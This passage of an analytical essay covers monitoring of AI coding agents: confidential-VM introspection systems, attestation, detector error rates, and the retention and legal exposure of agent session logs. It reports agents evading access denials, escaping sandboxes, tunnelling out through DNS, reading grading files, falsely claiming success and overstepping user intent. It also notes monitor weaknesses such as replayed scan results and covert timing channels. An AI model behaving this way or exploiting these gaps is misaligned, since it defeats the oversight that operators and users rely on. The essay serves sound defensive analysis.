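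The firmware can also choose when to scan, so a host cooperating with an attacker receives no scan request to warn the attacker about. This is an advantage over 00SEVen, though perhaps a smaller one than Qu and colleagues suggest. The host can measure how long each entry into the guest takes, and a scan would make some entries longer. If the scans came at regular intervals, the host could predict the next one.

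Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye on Arm's simulator with Diamorphine, a publicly available rootkit. RealmEye found the hidden process and the two altered entries in the system call table. Listing 50 processes took about 1.16 million simulated processor cycles, and locating and checking the system call table took 192 million. These cycle counts can't be converted into times on real hardware because the simulator doesn't model the processor's caches. Each request from the host took about 502 microseconds, almost all of it spent outside the monitor, so 200 separate requests would take about a tenth of a second.

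The process test was fairly easy for RealmEye, which reads the kernel's process list. Diamorphine, as Qu and colleagues used it, hides a process from programs in the guest but leaves it in that list. The test doesn't cover rootkits that remove a process from the list.

The scan results are also not fully protected. The prototype's encryption key is fixed in its code, and the method for agreeing on a new key through attestation has been designed but not implemented. Each result is 16 bytes and contains only a process count and a status code, with no room for a sequence number, so a malicious host could apparently save a clean result and send it again after an attack.

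The RMM firmware protects every confidential VM on the server, so a bug in monitoring code added to it could expose all of them, whereas a bug in 00SEVen would normally expose only one. Qu and colleagues think a similar design could work in Intel's TDX module, but they know of no public introspection system for TDX.

### Putting it on the only way out

Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, pairs the agent's confidential VM with a second one, the Airlock VM, which handles all of the agent's network and file operations. The agent's VM has no usable network card or disk of its own. Airlock does not infer the contents of the agent's memory.

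Airlock's threat model is the strictest of the four. The agent may be malicious from the start and may control its machine's kernel. The host may also be malicious and cooperate with the agent. Airlock relies on the hardware, the firmware (including Airlock's changes to the RMM) and all the software in the Airlock VM. It also assumes that the user has chosen a sensible policy.

When the agent runs the curl upload, Airlock handles it as follows:

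1. The agent's machine sends a request to open notes.txt to a file server in the Airlock VM. The server checks the user's file policy, provides the file and queues a record.
2. OpenShell's broker catches curl's attempt to connect and passes it to the supervisor in the Airlock VM, which checks the network policy.
3. The Airlock VM sends a record of the connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service, and waits for a signed receipt.
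4. The supervisor opens the connection from the Airlock VM's own network card and relays the data.

The Airlock VM checks every request, even if the agent controls its own machine's kernel. The modified firmware also removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and prevents that machine from sharing more. The two protected machines exchange data through memory that the host can't read.

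Real credentials stay in the Airlock VM, so an agent that found another route to the internet would not have them.

The ledger protects old records even if an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM. File accesses don't wait for a receipt, and the Airlock VM normally sends their records in batches every two seconds. The attacker could therefore suppress the last few seconds of records for file accesses, DNS queries and unencrypted web requests, but not the record of an HTTPS connection that had already opened. During quiet periods the Airlock VM sends a record every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a broken logger. Each ledger entry holds at most 8 KiB, so in a busy period it may contain only a count of the records that didn't fit.

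Abdollahi and colleagues measured these costs:

| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two virtual machines | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Two programs in one machine | 51% to 70% lower |
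| Most file operations | Direct access to the disk | At most 14% worse |
| Small writes, each forced to disk at once | Direct access to the disk | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |
| Average agent task, without the ledger | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Average agent task, with the ledger | 85.7 seconds, without a ledger | 95.0 seconds |

The faster signalling comes from a firmware change that lets the two machines notify each other without going through the host. This reduces the overhead of the two-machine design, but it doesn't mean Airlock is faster than an ordinary sandbox.

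The large loss of socket throughput had little effect on whole tasks. Throughput was still at least 4.1 gigabits per second, and the board's network card is limited to 2.5, so downloads would reach the card's limit first. Model calls also took more than 70% of the task time. Time spent on local work, such as running commands and handling requests, rose by a third.

Waiting for the ledger added about a quarter of a second to each new HTTPS connection. The average task opened nearly 15 such connections, mostly to call the model. A task that contacted hundreds of servers would slow down much more.

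The results for whole tasks come from 12 tasks with six runs each, and the number of steps the agent took varied between runs. The comparison system already ran in a confidential VM, so the extra time comes from adding the second machine and the ledger, not from memory encryption.

These measurements all come from a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board, which lacks Arm CCA. Software on the board imitates the protected machines without providing the real hardware's security. Abdollahi and colleagues separately used an emulator to check that the system works correctly. They expect lower overhead on real hardware, but nobody has been able to test this. They support their security claims by analysing the design, and they report no trial in which a capable agent tried to break out.

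Airlock explicitly excludes physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, denial of service, incorrect output from the agent, and misuse of remote services that the policy permits. If an agent made a harmful upload to a permitted site, Airlock would therefore record the connection but not stop the upload. Airlock also leaves some covert channels open. An agent working with the host could encode data in the timing of its requests or in the few hardware accesses that the host still handles.

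### Who gets the view back

| System | Who controls the monitor | Who receives its output | What must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00SEVen | The machine's owner | The owner | AMD's hardware and the monitor, with no cooperation between the host and the attacker |
| SEVmonitor | The machine's owner | The owner's second confidential VM | AMD's hardware, the second machine, and the guest kernel or inner hypervisor |
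| RealmEye | The firmware supplier, with the owner able to request scans | The owner | Arm's hardware and the RMM |
| Airlock | The user, who sets the policy | The ledger and anyone allowed to read it | Arm's hardware, the modified RMM and the Airlock VM, plus the ledger for old records |

For a hosted coding agent, the virtual machine's owner is normally the AI company that started it, not the user whose code is inside. 00SEVen could let the company inspect its sandboxes without letting the cloud provider read them, but the user's files would be just as exposed to the AI company as before. If the user owned the machine instead, the AI company would receive nothing without the user's agreement.

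### Checking the monitor before sending data

Attestation could partly satisfy both the AI company and the user. The company could publish a monitor that examines the whole sandbox but can send out only a short list of alerts. Before uploading anything, the user's software would check the attestation report to confirm that the machine had started with exactly this monitor and no other way for the company to get in. The company would check the same report to make sure the user hadn't removed the monitor.

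For *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves to users that an agent's response passed through a particular open-source safety filter, while keeping the developer's agent private. The filter runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment whose security depends on Amazon's hypervisor. For each response, the enclave signs a report that covers the filter's code and a hash of the user's input and the response.

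The user's check failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with altered filter code, all 100 with an altered report and all 100 with an altered response. Filtering and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it. Creating a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent.

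A filter could have a valid report and still miss many unsafe examples. Llama Guard 3, one of the two filters that Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of them. Publishing the filter's code also lets a malicious developer practise getting around it. An AI company that published its monitor would give attackers the same opportunity.

Jin and colleagues also warn that the agent, which loads after the measurement, might run commands in the enclave and bypass the filter. They suggest limiting the developer's part to prompts that can't execute anything. That wouldn't work for a coding agent, which has to run commands, so the monitor would need stronger separation from the agent, such as 00SEVen's privilege levels or Airlock's second machine.

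Even then, someone has to read the monitor's source code, build it and confirm that the result matches the measurement. They also have to check that the company can't later load new rules that send out more data, or that any such change would appear in a new attestation report. Most users would leave this work to an auditor. Attestation doesn't show who reads an alert after it leaves the machine, or how long they keep it.

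Two proposals would extend what an attestation report covers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would add evidence of which data centre is running the machine, which matters because of the physical attacks. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) would attest whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. A monitor would still have to make that judgement, which could be wrong even if it is signed.

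The user's data also goes outside the sandbox. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the tools, memory services and outside interfaces that an agent uses. In Airlock's tests, the agent ran in a protected machine but called its model through OpenAI's ordinary interface, so OpenAI still received whatever the agent sent to the model.

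## Turning records into alerts, and how often innocent sessions are opened

A monitor that can send out only alerts still needs a way to select which sessions to flag. Operators can apply fixed rules to single events, compare a run statistically with other runs, or give the whole record to a second AI model. All of these methods flag some harmless sessions, and a person then usually opens the session and reads what the user was doing. The number of innocent users affected depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare misuse is.

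### Fixed rules over single events

A rule checks one thing about one event, such as whether a program opened a private key. AgentSpy, which records from the guest kernel, bases its security analysis on such rules. Bühler and colleagues wrote rules against reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's working folder, running programs from untrusted places, gaining privileges, and contacting hosts not on a permitted list.

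In their example, an attacker has hidden a helper script in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The script uploads the user's SSH keys. The trajectory has only one tool call, but the system calls show curl opening the private key and then connecting to the attacker's server, drop.example.net. Two rules match, and each alert gives the rule and details of the process, such as its command line. An analyst could understand these alerts without seeing the key or the conversation.

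To test the rules, Bühler and colleagues used Skill-Inject, a published collection of attacks hidden in skills. They chose one attack from each of five categories and ran each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that had the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them. It caught every case of data theft, file destruction, denial of service and malware.

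The four it missed were all backdoors. The script added an attacker's server to the project's Git settings as another place to send code. This changed a file in the working folder, where the agent may write, and contacted no server, so no rule matched. The harm would come later, if the agent pushed code to that server. A rule against new Git destinations would catch the attack, but developers often add them for good reasons.

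AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 50 runs, but only 32 could have produced one, because the other 18 contained a real attack. Even if those 32 runs were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. The runs covered only five tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 32 independent runs would be. AgentSpy's users can also extend the permitted list for each task, which an operator with thousands of unknown tasks can't easily do. As the paper describes it, the private-key rule would match an ordinary git push over SSH, because ssh normally opens the user's key to log in.

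The recording had no measurable effect on speed, but the test could have detected only a large effect. Repeated runs of the same task varied so much that Bühler and colleagues would have needed between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition to confirm the small differences they saw.

Rules can also search text. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that includes a check for passwords and access tokens in each prompt before the prompt goes to the model. The check flagged 212 credentials in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 were real. It has to scan every prompt in full, but nobody has to read the prompts. It works because secrets have a recognisable form. Li and colleagues found that such checks fail when the danger depends on what a tool does or on the company's own policies.

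### Comparing one run with others

AgentSpy's other analysis counts the commands, files and hosts in each run and measures how alike two runs are. For each kind of resource, it converts the counts to proportions and calculates:

similarity = sum of the smaller proportions / sum of the larger proportions

Suppose one run contacts Crossref ten times and OpenAlex, another scholarly database, twice. A second run does the same but also contacts drop.example.net once. The proportions are 10/12, 2/12 and 0 in the first run, and 10/13, 2/13 and 1/13 in the second. Adding the smaller proportion for each host gives 12/13, and adding the larger gives 14/13, so the similarity is 12/14, or 0.86.

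Three harmless runs of the bibliography task had pairwise host similarities of 0.67, 0.76 and 0.79. The run that contacted the attacker's server would therefore have looked more normal than any of these. The measure responds to changes in the agent's general approach, and a single harmful act hardly affects it.

It does distinguish one task from another. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than a set that included another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task for having the least similar skills.

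Two of the researchers then used the reports to look for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. They examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 18%, at least one run did something unrelated to the task, including the 7% in which the agent read the files used to grade it. In 17%, at least one run reached the result without some or all of the guidance in the skills.

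These percentages come from people reading the reports, and the trajectories too when the agent's intent was unclear, so they are not automated detection rates. Some of the behaviour was mild, such as a web search about the bibliography that counted as unrelated because the task hadn't asked for one. The six cases with grading files are more serious. All of them involved DeepSeek's model, and in two tasks it ran the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

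The comparison needs the names of commands, files and hosts, but not file contents. It also needs several runs of the same task. A user's job normally runs once, so an operator would have to compare it with other people's work, and unusual work is not evidence of misuse.

Other statistical detectors learn from labelled examples and read the text of the run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple word-frequency classifier against an AI judge at finding runs where an agent had falsely claimed success. When each flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. If only one run in 1,000 contained one, about 99% of the classifier's flags would be wrong.

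### Giving the whole record to a second model

Deleting a remote branch is a serious mistake unless the user asked for it. A second model can compare the agent's actions with the user's instructions. AgentSight includes system calls in this comparison, but the monitors that companies have deployed mostly read trajectories.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads the full conversation, including the model's reasoning and the output of every tool. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and passed only suspicious ones to people. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it by assembling a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong. Rules that check one event at a time could easily miss this.

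OpenAI's figures cover the first five months, when the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from employees who were deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed. The figures don't include how many alerts the reviewers confirmed, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them.

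OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a larger system with four automated layers before a person gets involved. They work as follows:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They err towards raising false alarms, and a random 5% of the activity that they pass goes to the next layer anyway. Internal coding traffic skips the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.
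2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For internal coding traffic, it does this at the end of each turn.
3. If that model flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's earlier history and run code in a sandbox.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains.

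The last layer uses outside records to check a suspicion. If a transcript suggests that an agent reached a forbidden server, but a complete network log contains no such connection, the system can rule that out without anyone opening the session.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with these monitors running. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and over 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own reconstruction, and no misalignment monitors were running on those evaluations at the time. In a live case in September, a model in training reached the internet through DNS queries. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Neither result includes any information about false alarms. False alarms now matter outside the company too, because OpenAI has added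 similar monitoring to all customer use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such model, a classifier that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. It missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission, such as taking "clean up the PR" as approval to overwrite the branch's history.

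This classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. Adding this material back made the results worse on the test of overeager actions. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic made these choices for security, but they also matter for privacy because a second model can apparently work without seeing most of the files an agent has read. It does need the user's instructions to avoid false alarms.

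### What reviewers found in real sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, ran a model-based detector over its own staff's agent sessions and reviewed 610 that it had flagged:

| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all the undecided cases had been harmful, the total would have been only 8%. Most of the flagged work resembled an attack because defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting involve many of the same steps. Snowflake warns that these results don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

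Information about people's jobs greatly reduced false alerts. In a trial with about 6,000 sessions from penetration testers, whose job is to attack the company's systems with permission, Snowflake found that the detector at first flagged activity by every participant. It issued no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. In a control group of engineering staff with about 12,000 trajectories, it flagged three people. One of the three cases was a real problem, in which an agent had ended a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The detector now flags fewer than 0.2% of Snowflake's roughly 18,000 trajectories a day, which is still up to 36. An employer can look up who has permission to test a system, but an AI company that hosts agents for customers often can't.

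Uber's results show that a detector can perform very differently on a benchmark and in use. On 302 test tasks, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. In production, where it processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false and another 17% to be correct but harmless, mainly because they came from Uber's own security testers. Most of the false alerts came from long, complex sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase. Li and colleagues note that many of these were cautious referrals, and that the benchmark wasn't meant to match how often incidents really occur.

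The two results are compatible. With no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, or about 115 false alerts in 10,000 sessions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a test would need about 3,000 harmless sessions with no alerts. Those sessions would also have to resemble the ones the operator's users run.

### Ten thousand sessions a day

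Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- Of the 10 harmful sessions, the detector flags 9.
- Of the 9,990 harmless sessions, it flags about 100.
- People therefore open about 109 sessions, of which 9, or about 8%, are harmful.

More generally, if *p* is the proportion of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

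harmful share of opened sessions = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The share of opened sessions that are harmful depends heavily on *p*, which the operator usually doesn't know. It would be nearly half if one session in 100 were harmful, but below 1% if only one in 10,000 were. Catching all 10 harmful sessions would raise the share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

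A second automated stage can cut false alarms by checking the 109 flagged sessions before a person sees them. Published tests of similar stages give a rough idea of how much. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent that investigates security alerts kept 97.1% of the real alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. Adding a second stage to Anthropic's auto mode reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%, so that stage kept about 89% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. AIDA, the system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), missed 3.1% of attack alerts, and its reported precision implies that it flagged about 1.2% of harmless ones as attacks.

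Applying these rates to the 109 flagged sessions gives:

| Second stage | Harmful sessions people open | Innocent sessions people open | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 8.7 | 27 | 25% |
| Anthropic's second stage | 8.0 | 4.7 | 63% |
| AIDA | 8.7 | 1.2 | 88% |

The last column is probably too optimistic for agent sandboxes. Nearly all of AIDA's attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, which look much the same each time. On the same alerts, the best earlier method missed 40.4% of attacks, and at that rate the second stage would discard about four of the nine harmful sessions. The first stage has also already misclassified every false alarm that reaches the second, so if both stages use similar models, they may make the same mistakes.

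Harmful sessions that the first stage dismisses never reach the second. When Li and colleagues removed Uber's first stage and sent every benchmark task to the slower model, detection rose from 67% to about 80%. The change added two false alarms and raised the cost by 29%, to only about three cents a task, or roughly $310 for 10,000 tasks. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, so checking 109 alerts would cost $12 a day. Saving money is a weak reason to have people read the first stage's alerts directly.

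Anthropic's 0.4% error rate is per action, not per session. If 100 actions in a session reach the classifier and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, rightly or wrongly, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a mistaken block usually just makes the agent try another approach. If every block sent the session to a reviewer instead, an operator with 10,000 sessions a day and Gusto's rate would open 1,000 of them.

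The people who open sessions also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* cites operational data suggesting that experienced security analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real alerts and reject 70% to 80% of false ones when they are short of time. At those rates, 20 to 30 of the 100 innocent users would be treated as suspects after someone had read their work. A long run of harmless cases may make this worse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and put one clearly dangerous command among the actions they were asked to approve. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approving commands while coding is different from investigating alerts, but a reviewer without a second stage would also see mostly harmless cases, 11 out of every 12.

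The 100 innocent sessions are probably not spread evenly among users. Snowflake's and Uber's false or harmless alerts came largely from security testing, troubleshooting and work on large codebases, which the people responsible do every day. If a user ran one session each working day and one in five triggered a false alert, they would have a session opened about once a week.

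## What user data monitoring exposes, and what law and policy allow

A reviewer who opens a flagged session may see a few lines of code or a stranger's medical history, depending on what the user gave the agent and where the operator placed the recorder. Many agents now receive far more than a code repository. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer, works in the apps its user connects, and starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

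### What a working sandbox holds

Tests of an older agent show that private material turns up quickly, even in ordinary errands that weren't designed to be medical or confidential. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, controlled a web browser and worked from screenshots, so it captured whatever was on the page. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave it 100 prompts that resembled expected use. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication.

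Each recorder position exposes a different part of this material:

| What the sandbox holds | Where the operator can read the contents | What other records reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Trajectory, guest memory, disk, decrypted traffic to the model | File names and the repository's host |
| Passwords and access tokens | Guest memory, decrypted request headers, sometimes command-line arguments | That a program opened a key file |
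| Mail, calendars and chat | Trajectory, guest memory, decrypted traffic | The mail provider, and when and how much data moved |
| Screenshots | Trajectory, guest memory, decrypted traffic to the model | Regular large uploads to the model |
| Client or patient records | Trajectory, guest memory, disk, decrypted traffic | File names, and the hosts of clinics, courts or banks |

Some designs reduce what monitoring exposes. A confidential VM stops the host from reading guest memory, and a proxy that adds credentials to requests keeps the real tokens out of the guest.

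Much of this data concerns people who never agreed to be monitored. A mailbox contains messages other people wrote, and a shared calendar shows where colleagues will be. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International says it wants AI companies to explain what happens to the data of a user's family and employer, as well as the user's own.

Monitoring also creates new data. OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs may contain classifier outputs along with prompts and responses. A label such as "possible self-harm" next to an account can be more sensitive than anything the user typed, and it may be wrong. Participants at a privacy workshop OpenAI held in Dublin also said that inferred information can be more sensitive than the raw data (OpenAI, 2026).

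### What metadata gives away

An operator that never decrypts anything can still learn a lot. Here is an invented morning in the life of a personal assistant agent, using only host names and one file name:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 08:02 | Connection to a mail provider |
| 08:04 | Connection to a cancer clinic's booking site |
| 08:11 | The agent opens sick_leave_request.docx |
| 08:19 | Connection to a life insurer |
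| 08:40 | Connection to a firm of employment lawyers |

Most people would conclude that the user has cancer and is worried about losing their job. They could be wrong, because the user might be helping a parent or building websites for clinics. A wrong guess can also harm the user if it ends up in a file about them.

In 2016, Jonathan Mayer and two colleagues at Stanford University published a study that tested this kind of inference on the phone records of more than 800 volunteers. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group, spoken briefly to a medical laboratory and called a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred, without hearing any of the calls, that the volunteer had a heart rhythm disorder, and they confirmed it from public information.

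AI companies already collect metadata about their users. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists times of access, actions taken and the people a user interacts with. Adding a sandbox's connections and file names would give a much more detailed picture of the user's day.

### How the records can harm people

The most obvious harm is that someone on the operator's staff looks at user data without a good reason. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of female customers over several months, and stopped only because a colleague noticed. Ring couldn't say how many others had done the same, because it hadn't monitored access. Shorter retention at least limits how far back someone can look. The surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention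 to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Neither company runs AI agents, but an AI company's reviewers have a similar opportunity to misuse their access.

A breach of the monitoring store affects users even if every employee behaves well. The store may gather credentials from thousands of short-lived sandboxes into one database, and some will still work. A breach can also start at a supplier. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* mentions OpenAI's November 2025 breach through Mixpanel, an analytics company, which exposed names and email addresses of API users but no conversations. A stolen archive of decrypted agent traffic would be much worse, because it could include both conversations and working credentials.

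Operators can also reuse data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that an authorised OpenAI programme had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve the model's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first uses a filter to remove personal details. But International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that reviewers also receive a summary of the user's earlier interactions, sometimes with location information, and that OpenAI admits the filter can miss unusual identifying details. The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

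People who expect to be watched may stop doing legitimate things. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading those articles is lawful, but some people apparently decided not to risk it. The study concerned government surveillance and web pages, so it doesn't show how many people would avoid giving a monitored agent a medical question or a draft complaint about their boss. Operators would also find this self-censorship hard to detect, because sessions that never happen leave no record.

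A court can also order the operator to hand over what it has stored, whatever the privacy policy promised.

### The ChatGPT log orders

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what the model reproduces. They feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete those conversations. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

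The order overrode both users' deletions and OpenAI's normal deletion schedule. OpenAI told users that it had to retain consumer ChatGPT and API content from then on, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, a provider promises not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request, so there were no logs to preserve. The order also excluded ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI's duty under the order to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025.

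The second dispute was over whether OpenAI had to hand over logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In December Wang refused to change the order, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it on January 5, 2026. Stein thought the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could use the logs adequately protected users' privacy. He also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI.

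Both orders matter to operators of agent sandboxes because a court can suspend a promise to delete data after 30 days without warning the user. Never creating logs protects users better, although a court might still order an operator to start preserving data that its systems briefly hold. Identifying details would also be harder to remove from agent session records than from chats. A session record may identify its user through a repository address, a home directory or the names of colleagues, and deleting all of these could make the record useless as evidence.

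### What operators keep and who may look

OpenAI's Operator was an early sign that providers would keep agent data longer than chatbot data. CCStartup's *OpenAI’s Operator saves deleted data months longer than ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI could keep deleted chats, browsing history and screenshots for up to 90 days, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it needed the extra time to combat misuse of a new kind of tool, according to *OpenAI’s Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*. Operator's system card also provided for automated and human review.

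These periods start when the user deletes something, so data that nobody deletes can stay much longer. *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a guide by the consultancy DataNorth updated in September 2026, still lists a 90-day period for text, screenshots and session data from ChatGPT's cloud browser. It also notes that deleting a chat doesn't delete what ChatGPT has saved in its memory.

A dot's information is spread across ChatGPT memory, the dot's own computer and outside apps, which have their own retention rules. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI promises a protected workspace for each dot and a separate check before a dot acts. Pausing a dot stops its work but may not delete any data, and the 30-day period for deleted chats may not cover files on the dot's computer.

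For developers, the current terms are more precise:

| Service | What the company keeps by default | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | Automated systems, and people in some cases |
| OpenAI's hosted containers | Files until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Covered by the terms of the service that uses the container |
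| OpenAI's agents interface | Abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and stored agent data until deletion | As for the API, with no ZDR option |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for businesses | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days | Automated systems, then a few approved reviewers if needed |

Even zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Data that an agent sends to another company's service falls under that company's rules. Encrypted cached data from earlier prompts can also stay on a processor's local storage for up to 24 hours.

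Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule on June 9, 2026, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As of November, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies by default to those models and their successors, including Fable 5.2, on every platform that offers them. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's agent platform, the stored data stays with the cloud provider. It also says that no Anthropic employee can read the data by default, but approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

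This is a better arrangement than the one at Ring, but customers have to trust Anthropic's account of it unless they have access logs, which eligible organisations can request. As an exception to the deletion rule, Anthropic may keep flagged content beyond 30 days, so a false alarm can expose an innocent user's session to a reviewer and keep it on file longer. When users send feedback, such as a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years.

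Since May 2026, administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace have been able to view, export and delete any member's conversations, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. They also control how long the workspace keeps its data. Slack lists a similar arrangement for ChatGPT agents that companies add to their Slack channels.

### Why companies keep the data, and why customers object

The main safety argument is that some misuse looks harmless one request at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, as saying that risks often appear only over multiple interactions. She gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access and what security tools can detect. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that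 sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. A monitor that discards each request immediately could not link these attempts.

Stolen accounts are another reason to monitor use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without a record of normal use to compare against. In these cases, monitoring also benefits the customer.

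These arguments support keeping some data for some time, but they don't justify 30 days specifically. Anthropic describes the kinds of attack it wants to catch but doesn't say how many it found only because it had stored data. OpenAI took about two months to discover that its agent had accessed the Medicare portal, and a 30-day log would have been gone by then. Keeping logs for 90 days would have covered that case, but the same argument could justify keeping them for a year.

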